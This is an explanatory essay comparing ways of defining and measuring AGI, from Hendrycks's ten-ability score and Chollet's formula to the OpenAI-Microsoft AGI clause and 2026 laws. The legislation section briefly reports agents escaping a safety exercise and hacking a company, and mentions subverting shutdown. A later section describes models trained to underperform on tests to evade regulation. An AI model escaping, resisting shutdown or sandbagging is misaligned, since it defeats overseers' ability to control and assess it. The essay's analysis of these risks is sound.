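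The result is a grid with two columns, for narrow and general systems, and a row for each level of performance. To qualify for a level in the general column, a system has to reach it on most cognitive tasks. From Level 2 upwards, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of literate, fluent adults. Morris and colleagues also place several well-known definitions of AGI among these levels.

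| Level | Performance required | Definitions of AGI that belong here |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg's own, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | |
| 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | OpenAI's |
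| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | |

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was at Level 4 in the narrow column. In September 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals were at Level 1 in the general column. They were Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right.

The ladder of AGI levels partly eases the dispute over definitions. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said in 2023 that AGI had arrived, but by OpenAI's definition it had not. Their claim refers to Level 1 on the ladder and OpenAI's definition to Level 4, so both could be right.

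However, the grid does not specify which tasks count. Morris and colleagues say that a clear classification would need a standard set of tasks, but they do not supply one. Without it, "most" has no fixed meaning. For example, a system that reaches the 50th percentile in six of ten tasks is Competent. One of the four tasks it fails is accountancy. If someone splits accountancy into bookkeeping, payroll, tax, auditing and forecasting, and the system fails all five, the same system has passed six of 14 tasks and is no longer Competent.

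"Most" is also hard to reconcile with the principle that a general system must be able to learn. If learning is one task among many, a system can fail it and still pass most of the list. Performance has six levels but breadth has only two, so a system that can do forty kinds of work must be put in the same category as one that can do four thousand. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) addresses this last problem by also dividing generality into levels.

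### Ten abilities and a score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) supply a list of tasks for measuring AGI, which they define as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took the tasks from the psychology of human intelligence. For more than a century, psychologists have given people many different tests and worked out which scores rise and fall together. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory sorts the results into broad abilities, such as working memory, each made up of narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

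| Ability | One of the sample tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Supply the missing letter in "do_r" | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens someone has after buying more | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0% | 7% |
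| Working memory | Pick out the nonsense words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film seen last weekend | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
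| Speed | Find the largest of several numbers quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* gave GPT-5's score as 58% when it announced the test, and some accounts still repeat that figure. The current version of the paper gives 57%, the sum of the ten scores. In August 2026, the project's website still listed only these two models, so it did not show how much of the gap later models had closed. Hendrycks and colleagues predicted in 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

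Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, even though they know an enormous amount, because they learned it in training and using them afterwards does not change what they have learned. GPT-5 can keep track of a long document within a single conversation, which counts as working memory, but it cannot recall the document in a new conversation the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia". Developers compensate by feeding the model a long record of earlier work or by letting it search stored files. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", which hide the weakness, use a lot of computing power and fail on tasks that last for days or weeks.

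Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but 0% for memory storage would have amnesia, which would severely limit what it could do, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. They also acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall to 51%. Leaving memory storage out would raise it to 63%. The paper compares the mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. If that comparison is right, adding up the scores is a strange way to combine them. Using the lowest score instead would put both models at zero and hide all the progress between them.

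The total is also less exact than it looks. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but they deliberately do not tie the score to a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available, so different graders may reach different totals. Because the questions can vary, a developer cannot raise the score simply by training a model on one published set, but a difference of a few points between two graders' totals may come from the graders rather than the systems.

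### Human tests and machine test-takers

Human intelligence tests rely on inference. A psychologist asks someone to repeat a string of digits because, among people, the result correlates with many other abilities that are harder to test. A machine that repeats digits perfectly may have none of those other abilities, so testers have to check whether the same correlations hold for machines.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tries to measure general intelligence in language models using the definition from psychology. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In psychology, "general intelligence" refers to this correlation, not to the number of things a person can do. Krakauer treated 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025 as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests, then calculated how much of the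 difference between models a single combined score could explain. For the 19 models with results on all of five main benchmarks, it explained 90%, compared with the usual 40–60% in people.

Krakauer gives good reasons not to conclude from this that language models are more "generally intelligent" than people in Spearman's sense. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, which pushes the correlations up. The same thing would happen if a psychologist tested children aged four to eighteen as one group, since the older ones would do better at both spelling and long jump. The models have also learned from much the same text, and their makers work to improve their results on the benchmarks.

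Krakauer's figures also changed over time. On four benchmarks, a single score explained 92% of the differences among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to release models specialised in reasoning. The drop would fit the idea that models are becoming more jagged, but the later figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer says is too little data to confirm a change.

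Others doubt that these tests measure a fixed quantity even in people. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that intelligence tests reflect the values and conditions of their time. Schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which hardly anyone could do a few hundred years ago, but that does not make them more intelligent than the adults of the past. Hendrycks and colleagues concede part of this point, acknowledging that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral.

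It is also unclear how an actual well-educated adult would do on their test. They say 100% represents someone who has mastered every area, which a degree doesn't guarantee. Some of the tasks suit machines better than people. One is generating a short video of somebody typing, which few adults could do without a camera.

### Testing people as well

Google DeepMind's later work starts from this gap. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Morris, say that earlier tests such as Hendrycks's and Chollet's do not cover the whole range of human thinking and lack solid comparisons with people. They also divide the mind into ten parts, but a different ten. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning.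 The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these.

Testers would give a system many tasks for each faculty, ideally private ones it cannot have seen in training. They would give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The result is a profile showing the percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty, with no total score. A system below the human median on any faculty has a serious weakness, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Even then, Burnell and colleagues would want to investigate further, because no sample includes everything people can do.

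The new comparison group is easier to beat than the one used in the 2023 scale. Under that scale, a system that wrote legal contracts would have been compared with people who could write them, but most people in the new sample could not. The difference matters less if the tasks test basic faculties such as attention, which all adults have practice using.

The two research groups would probably disagree about a chatbot that saves notes and looks them up the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues would see a contortion that conceals a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, regardless of how it gets its results. They acknowledge that if a system can search the internet during a memory test, the test measures its searching. At a minimum, they require that the people in the sample get the same tools. This seems fair for comparing performance,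 but a tester who wants to know what the model itself can remember still has to take the notes away.

The plan was published without results for any real system. It profiles three imaginary systems, and the paper says that good tests are scarce for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. In a blog post also titled *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build more tests. Nobody has yet shown that the ten faculties predict how well a system handles real work, and the paper calls for research on that too.

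### General relative to what?

Anyone designing one of these measures has to choose a set of tasks. Angshul Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI* argues that without such a choice, calling a system AGI has no definite meaning. The paper treats AGI as a relation between a system and four things: a family of tasks, the probability of meeting each one, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. A system counts as AGI relative to these if it meets nine conditions, including success on a broad range of tasks, quick adaptation and improvement with experience. Most of the conditions allow a set rate of failure.

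The central theorem is that changing the probabilities of tasks can change whether a system counts as generally intelligent. The proof takes one task that the system does well and another that it does badly. The system passes if it only ever meets the first task and fails if it only ever meets the second. This is true but unsurprising, and a world with only one task is an odd setting for a test of generality. The proof also doesn't establish that the system meets conditions such as improving with experience.

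A second theorem concerns small changes in the tasks a system meets. Suppose the breadth condition allows failure on 5% of tasks, and a system succeeds at all its current tasks but cannot read maps. If map-reading comes to make up 6% of its tasks, the system fails the condition. Majumdar concludes that an "arbitrarily small" change can undo a claim of AGI, but the proof relies on a change larger than the tolerated failure rate. If map-reading made up only 4% of tasks, this system would still pass. A smaller change is enough only if the system was already close to the failure limit.

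The argument about robustness has a similar flaw. Under the robustness condition, when testers alter the tasks slightly, for instance by rewording them, performance may get noticeably worse on only a small share of them. According to the theorem, the condition fails if performance gets worse on any share at all, but that follows only if the permitted share is zero.

Majumdar also proves that no program can correctly decide, from the code of any given system, whether it is AGI. The proof relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which establishes the same limit for every property of what programs do, except those that all programs share or all lack. The same limit applies to whether a program plays legal chess, yet people can still check chess programs. Rice's theorem also concerns programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's systems have limited budgets. If the time and the number of tasks are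 both finite, a tester could in principle try everything.

The paper also shows that a system's average score under the least favourable mix of tasks equals its score on its worst task. So a system that does well at every task in the family does well under any mix of them, and nobody needs to know the probabilities. Someone still has to choose the family. Majumdar is right that a claim of generality should state its tasks, and for a system with weaknesses it should also state how often those weaknesses come up. Legg and Hutter met this requirement in 2007 by giving each environment a weight. Hendrycks and colleagues meet it with ten equal weights, and the 2023 ladder doesn't meet it.

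### What the scores mix together

An exact definition lets critics say more precisely what they disagree with than an announcement that AGI has arrived does. Critics of Hendrycks's test can object to the weight for memory or the lack of a human sample, and calculate what difference a change would make. Anyone can check the score of zero for memory storage, and a new model could score above zero.

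But none of these scores separates skill that came from training from the ability to handle new tasks. Two models could both score 7% for on-the-spot reasoning even if one had been trained on a hundred thousand puzzles of the same kinds and the other had been trained on nothing like them. The second result would be far more impressive. This is why Chollet's formula accounts for prior knowledge and practice.

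Legg and Hutter's measure comes closest to distinguishing the ability to learn from built-in skill, because the agent has to work out what kind of environment it is in, and agents that learn quickly collect more reward. Legg and Hutter also say that solving a hard problem immediately shows experience rather than intelligence. But their formula adds up rewards whether they come from learning or from built-in strategies. An agent whose makers built in good strategies for the simplest environments would therefore score at least as well as one that discovered the same strategies itself.

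The 2023 ladder records only the level a system reaches. The private tasks in Google DeepMind's plan and the reworded questions that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would both stop a system from reciting answers it had seen, but neither prevents a developer from training a model on the same kinds of task. The DeepMind plan includes learning among its ten faculties, but good tests of learning are still scarce. On Hendrycks's test, the task that most directly requires working out something new is a card-sorting game in which the player must infer a hidden rule from being told "right" or "wrong". It counts for 1% of the total, compared with 10% for general knowledge, and GPT-5 scored zero on it.

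Psychologists similarly distinguish crystallised intelligence, which is what a person has already learned, from fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac applied this distinction to 591 language models in a 2024 study that Krakauer describes. They found that the models' scores on different tests rose and fell together, much as people's do, but saw little evidence of fluid intelligence. They proposed calling what the models had "artificial general achievement".

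## What happens when contracts, laws and forecasts depend on the term?

Researchers who disagree about how to measure AGI can publish rival scores, but companies whose contract changes when AGI arrives have to agree on the date. OpenAI and Microsoft had this problem from 2019 until April 2026, because their partnership included a clause about AGI. If a law banned AGI, a court would need an equally definite answer before it could punish anyone for building it.

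### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and provided computing infrastructure in return for access to its technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI planned to license only "pre-AGI technologies". VentureBeat reported that by 2023 OpenAI was saying its nonprofit board would decide when it had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover AGI. The aim was to stop Microsoft from misusing AGI, according to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*.

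The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. The risk grew as Microsoft built Copilot and other products on OpenAI's models. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that the company had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported.

The board's published standard was the definition in OpenAI's charter. Altman did not expect people to agree on when a system would meet it. "You and I will probably not agree on the month or even the year," he said in a 2024 interview that Scientific American quotes. A clause that takes effect on a particular day requires closer agreement on the date.

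OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly adopted a more definite threshold in 2023. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes The Information's December 2024 report that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The threshold came from OpenAI's cap on investors' profits, not from an estimate of what a general intelligence should earn.

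Reports differ on whether OpenAI actually had to earn the profits. In the passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI's systems needed only "the ability to generate" them, so the company might have made its case with a convincing business plan. The Decoder and heise online describe profits that the systems actually generate. Under that reading, AGI would have been many years away, because OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 and to make no annual profit until 2029.

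Profit is a poor measure of general ability on either reading. A system that only chose which adverts to show people might earn $100 billion, while one as capable as any human might earn very little if competitors gave away something just as good. But accountants can at least count profits, and the threshold prevented OpenAI from shutting out its early investors before it was able to pay them in full.

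### Who gained from an early declaration?

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, which gave it possible leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too soon. That worry is hard to reconcile with a $100 billion threshold, which would have left the board little freedom, and the full contract is not public. The reports also disagree on how much Microsoft could lose. The Information wrote that a declaration could end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology, but The Decoder cites a source who said Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI.

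The philosopher Nick Bostrom joked to TRT World that, for practical purposes, AGI was whatever level of intelligence led OpenAI to cut its obligations to Microsoft. This was a fair description of a contract under which OpenAI both built the technology and judged whether it counted as AGI.

The companies changed the arrangement in October 2025, when OpenAI was restructuring as a for-profit company. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still decide when to declare AGI, but that an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. The companies changed the terms again six months later.

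| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether AGI exists | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Nobody |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Is that licence exclusive? | Yes, until AGI | No |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

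Under the October terms, OpenAI had good reasons to want the panel to confirm early that it had reached AGI. OpenAI could then stop sharing revenue with Microsoft and license its models to Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise lasted until 2030. Microsoft therefore gained from delay, but its stake of about 27% in OpenAI would have offset part of its losses by giving it a share of OpenAI's gains.

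The panel dealt with the conflict of interest by taking the final say away from OpenAI, but it did not clarify the definition. Experts have the same disagreements about AGI as everyone else, so the verdict could have depended heavily on who sat on the panel.

One provision of the October deal avoided the vagueness of "AGI" by setting limits on computing power, which engineers can measure without having any view about intelligence. The limits would apply to Microsoft's models if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, and they were set far above what the leading models of the time had needed.

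In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement, reported by OpenAI, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it had not changed. The arrangement lasted two more months. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the renegotiation began because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft thought this might break their contract.

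OpenAI's announcement of 27 April (OpenAI, 2026) does not mention AGI. It states that OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft (2026) published the same words. Willison concluded from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied, and WAM's *Microsoft, OpenAI rewrite partnership* (2026) reported that the new agreement eliminated it. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that OpenAI no longer has a formal duty to announce AGI. So when OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, none of the announced payments or licences depended on whether he was right.

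To get rid of the clause, Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence and OpenAI gave up the chance to stop its payments early. Both companies apparently preferred fixed dates to an argument about what AGI is.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission, asked a court to rule on whether its models, including GPT-4, were approaching AGI, according to Observer's *The Real Stakes Behind Elon Musk's Showdown with Sam Altman* (2026). A jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

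### What lawmakers wrote instead

The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that it is "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits every definition of AGI. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by choosing another term and defining it themselves. The texts below do so in very different ways.

| Text | Term | Operative words | Is a spam filter covered? | Is a leading chatbot's model covered? |
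|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI model | "displays significant generality" | No | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September 2026 | Artificial superintelligence | "match or exceed human cognitive performance" | No | Open to argument |
| US executive order, September 2026 | Super Intelligence | "encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" | Yes | Yes |

The European Union's AI Act requires less of a general-purpose AI model than any common definition requires of AGI. The model must display "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", with no comparison to humans and no requirement to learn. Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market must, among other duties, document how it works and summarise its training data. People could disagree about "significant" as much as about "general", so in July 2025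 the European Commission published guidelines with a rough numerical test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines exclude a model that can do only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, even if its training took ten times that many operations.

The Act adds stricter duties, including safety testing, for models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model may pose this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or ten trillion trillion. A developer can work out this number before training begins, and a regulator can check it against records of the chips used. But it measures the computing used to train a model rather than what the model can do. Better training methods produce equally capable models with less computing, and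 a developer can deliberately stop just below the threshold. The Commission can therefore also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and developers of models above it can argue that theirs is an exception.

The American bill concerns much more powerful AI and carries much heavier penalties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the full text was not yet available that day. The bill has not become law. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

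They define a system as superintelligent if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it has "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity".

The first of these is really a definition of AGI. It only requires a system to match humans, unlike Toner's use of the word, and "a broad range" might be half of what Hassabis would require. Chen and his colleagues could reasonably conclude that the ban covers current language models, while Todd might disagree. Under the bill, this disagreement could decide whether somebody goes to prison.

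The second definition is much closer to what worries the sponsors, but nobody can safely run the experiment that would prove a system meets it. Regulators would have to infer whether a system meets it from the system's lesser abilities.

The sponsors' summary also lists two dangerous capabilities that a new federal agency would make developers remove: subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Inspectors can check for specific behaviours like these without deciding how intelligent a system is. Sanders's announcement referred to a recent case in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

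The executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September, White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), changes the technology's name but not its legal meaning. Agencies "shall use 'Super Intelligence' and 'SI'" instead of the older names in letters, reports, websites and other documents that are not statutes, according to the text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that Trump had complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake".

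The order defines Super Intelligence by borrowing federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence. Under *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, that is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A spam filter meets this definition because it predicts which messages people don't want, so it now counts as a form of Super Intelligence for official purposes. This may be temporary, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, or until 28 November, to propose a new statutory definition, according to the Tribune's *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence*.

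Within one month, two branches of the same government used almost the same term for a technology that agencies should promote and for one that developers should go to prison for building. Each text has its own definition, so no court would confuse the two, but voters and journalists who see only the term easily could.

### How the milestone changes the forecast

Forecasts of AGI have no legal force, but people use them to choose careers, make investments and decide how urgently to regulate. Two forecasts can look decades apart partly because they concern different milestones.

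Suppose one group of forecasters expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers by 2030, and another expects AI to outperform most professionals in every non-physical occupation by 2050. A newspaper could report both as dates for AGI and conclude that the groups disagree by twenty years.

The difference between the milestones would account for some of the gap. AI research is a single occupation, done almost entirely on computers, and researchers can often check within hours whether an idea has worked. The second group's milestone covers every non-physical occupation, so its date depends on whichever one takes AI the longest. If AI outperformed the best lawyers, accountants and programmers but remained a mediocre diplomat, the milestone would not have been reached.

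But the forecasters could also disagree about when the same milestone will arrive. The first group may believe that AI able to do AI research would greatly speed up all later progress, and so expect the second milestone by 2032. The two groups would then disagree by 18 years about that milestone, and the difference in wording would explain only two years of the gap between their forecasts. Anyone comparing published forecasts therefore needs to know when each group expects the other's milestone, but few forecasts include that.

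To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to put different questions to similar people. Katja Grace and colleagues did so in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents, chosen at random, when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

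An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. AI has changed so much since then that neither date is very useful now, but the gap shows how strongly people react to the way a question describes AGI. A forecast that just says "AGI by 2030" is even less useful, because nobody will be able to tell in 2030 whether it was right.

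### Could a test of unfamiliar tasks do better?

A contract or a law needs a threshold that both sides can check and that developers cannot easily train a system to reach or stay below. Both sides can check profits and computing power, but these are weak measures of ability. The charter's definition concerns ability, but the two sides could argue for years about whether a system meets it. A test of out-of-domain ability might work better, because it would score a system on tasks that its developer had not prepared it for.

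Suppose OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to replace their panel with such a test. Whenever OpenAI declared AGI, an independent body would write 200 new kinds of task, give them to the system and to a group of people, and apply a pass mark set in the contract. The contract would also need to specify the computing power and tools the system could use. The body could publish the tasks afterwards, and Microsoft could check the marking.

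OpenAI would want to pass, so it would train its models on every kind of puzzle its staff could imagine. That wouldn't necessarily be cheating, because a model that became good at tasks unlike any of those puzzles would have the ability the test is meant to measure. The result would mislead only if the independent body wrote tasks much like the ones the models had practised. To avoid this, the body would have to be more inventive than OpenAI each time it wrote a test, and it would have far less money to do so.

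Even a fair pass might not have satisfied Microsoft, which wanted a return on its investment of more than $13 billion. Success at unfamiliar tasks is only loosely related to that return. 4gravitons argues that AGI, like a word processor, makes sense as a product, meaning a machine that covers enough tasks for people to use it instead of hiring someone. For a contract about money, that definition may be a better guide than a test of learning, but it doesn't give a date, just as nobody can name the day word processors replaced typists.

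A law like Sanders and Casar's reverses the incentive, because the developer wants its system to fail the test. Poor performance is easy to fake. A developer could train a model to give up on strange puzzles, or submit it without the tools that its customers get. Unfamiliar tasks offer some protection, since the developer can't train a model to fail at particular tasks without knowing what they are. But it could still train the model to do badly at anything that looks like a test. Regulators would need enough access to try to get the model's best performance themselves, and to compare it with what paying customers see.

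Ability at unfamiliar tasks may also be the wrong thing for the law to restrict. A system that learns new board games brilliantly could be harmless, while a narrower one could be very good at breaking into computers. An earlier American order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed in June, requires agencies to test for the danger directly. They must develop "a classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Under a voluntary scheme, developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

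The tests are secret, so developers can't train their models on them. But outsiders also can't check whether the tests are any good, and developers see the assessments only "as appropriate". This secrecy may be acceptable for a voluntary scheme, but it would be much harder to defend if a failed test could send someone to prison, because the accused couldn't challenge the result without seeing the questions.

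Forecasting is the easiest use for such a test. A question that names the test, the pass mark and the closing date has a clear answer, and forecasters can't influence the result. Developers may train their models towards the test, but forecasters can take that into account. But the question also becomes narrower. AI might pass a test of unfamiliar puzzles years before or after it could replace an accountant, so a student deciding whether to train as one would prefer a forecast about the job, even a vague one, to an exact forecast about the test.

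## Why judge a system by what it can do outside its training domain?

OpenAI and Microsoft could have written a test of unfamiliar tasks into their contract, but it would have been worthwhile only if success at such tasks is evidence of general ability. The best-known argument that it is comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which starts from a difference between human and machine chess players.

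### Why skill proves less in a machine

Someone who plays chess well had to learn it, using abilities that would also help with learning accountancy or Portuguese, so people reasonably take skill at chess as a sign of intelligence. Deep Blue's skill came from its makers, who worked out how a computer could play chess and wrote the program. Hernández-Orallo (2014) writes in *AI Evaluation* that Kasparov was really defeated by the research team, with the help of a powerful computer.

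Chollet argues that a machine can play chess without the abilities that people use to play it, although anyone with those abilities can learn the game. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell listed these abilities, including planning, perception, memory and several kinds of learning, and many of his colleagues assumed that a chess machine would need them too.

Chollet addresses an old complaint in AI, that people stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. He argues that critics of AI are usually right to do this, even though they seem to be moving the goalposts. They had assumed that only a general learner could do the task, and the machine's success showed that this was false.

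François Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" argues that developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or training data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with the best move, and copy the move from the stored situation most like the current one. With enough storage, it could play any video game well just by looking up moves. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the battle game Dota 2 and beat top players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

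A heavily trained machine may still have general ability, since it might be an excellent learner that also had a lot of practice. But its score in the game it practised isn't enough to determine whether its skill reflects general ability or only the practice.

### Tasks that nobody prepared for

To test whether a system has general ability, a tester has to use tasks that neither the system nor its makers prepared for. Makers who know the tasks in advance can solve them themselves and build the solutions into the system. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe looked at the kinds of question used in IQ tests and wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines to answer them. Hernández-Orallo reports that it averaged 96 on twelve tests, well within the normal human range, although its scores ran from 59 to 112.5. Its makers stressed that it was not intelligent. The psychologist Douglas Detterman later proposed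 a challenge with two levels, one in which programmers could see the types of test beforehand and one in which they couldn't. He would count a computer as truly intelligent only if it passed the second level.

A longer list of tasks doesn't solve the problem if developers know what is on it. Hernández-Orallo describes a "big switch" approach, in which a robot works out whether it is looking at a chessboard or a bridge table and starts the matching program. Someone could add programs for a hundred more games, and the robot still couldn't play a game it had no program for.

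Specialists knew the argument before Chollet made it famous. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wrote in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012) that chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* were unsuitable for measuring machine intelligence.

No test-taker arrives completely unprepared. People bring years of schooling, and Chollet thinks they are also born with some knowledge of objects, numbers, space and other agents' goals. A fair measure therefore has to account for how much preparation each test-taker had.

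### Chollet's formula

Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a system acquires skills over a chosen scope of tasks. It starts with the shortest program that does a task well enough. Legg and Hutter used a similar measure, based on the length of the shortest program, to weight their environments.

Priors, P, are the share of that program's information the system has before training. Experience, E, is the relevant new information the system receives in training, divided by the program's length. Repeated information counts again only if the learner failed to learn it before, so E can exceed 1 for a slow learner.

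Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the share of the program needed for a task that is still missing after combining the system's initial state with the simplest program that handles the training situations perfectly. One of Chollet's examples uses points on a line. The learner is told that −0.75 is a "no" and 0.15 is a "yes". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are "yes". If −0.1 then turns out to be a "yes" too, that rule fails, while a longer program that remembers both points and copies the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that handling surprises takes a longer program than the simplest one that fits the training data. With other data, the simple rule would have beaten the longer program, so the example shows only that a simple rule can fail.

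A system's intelligence is then

I = Avg [ ω × θ × Σ p × GD / (P + E) ]

where θ is the level of skill required and ω is the value that the tester places on reaching it. The sum Σ covers every course of training that gets the system to that level, each multiplied by its probability p, so a system that succeeds only half the time loses about half the credit. Avg is the average over all tasks in the scope.

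Suppose one learner of a new board game wins 90% of its matches after ten million practice games, and another wins 80% after 20 games. Chollet recommends comparing learners at the same level of skill, and a practice game may contain a lot of new information or none. His measure therefore differs from dividing win rate by practice games, which would make the second learner about 440,000 times as efficient as the first.

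In this example, the level is 80%, and the heavily trained learner (the "grinder") reached it after four million games. The shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long. Both learners start with 200 bits of that program, and both always succeed. The table adds a third player, whose makers secretly built in 950 bits of that program. The value ω is 1 throughout.

| | Grinder | Quick learner | Prepared player |
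|---|---|---|---|
| Games needed to reach 80% | 4 million | 20 | 20 |
| Priors (P) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Experience (E) | 7.8 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Generalisation difficulty (GD) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Score, 0.8 × GD / (P + E) | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.016 |

The quick learner scores 80 times as high as the grinder. It got half of the solution from its makers and its practice and had to work out the rest itself, while the grinder had seen so much of the game that little was left to work out. The prepared player has the same record as the quick learner, 80% after twenty games, but scores about a fiftieth as much. Someone who watched only the games could not tell these two apart, so a tester needs to know what the makers did.

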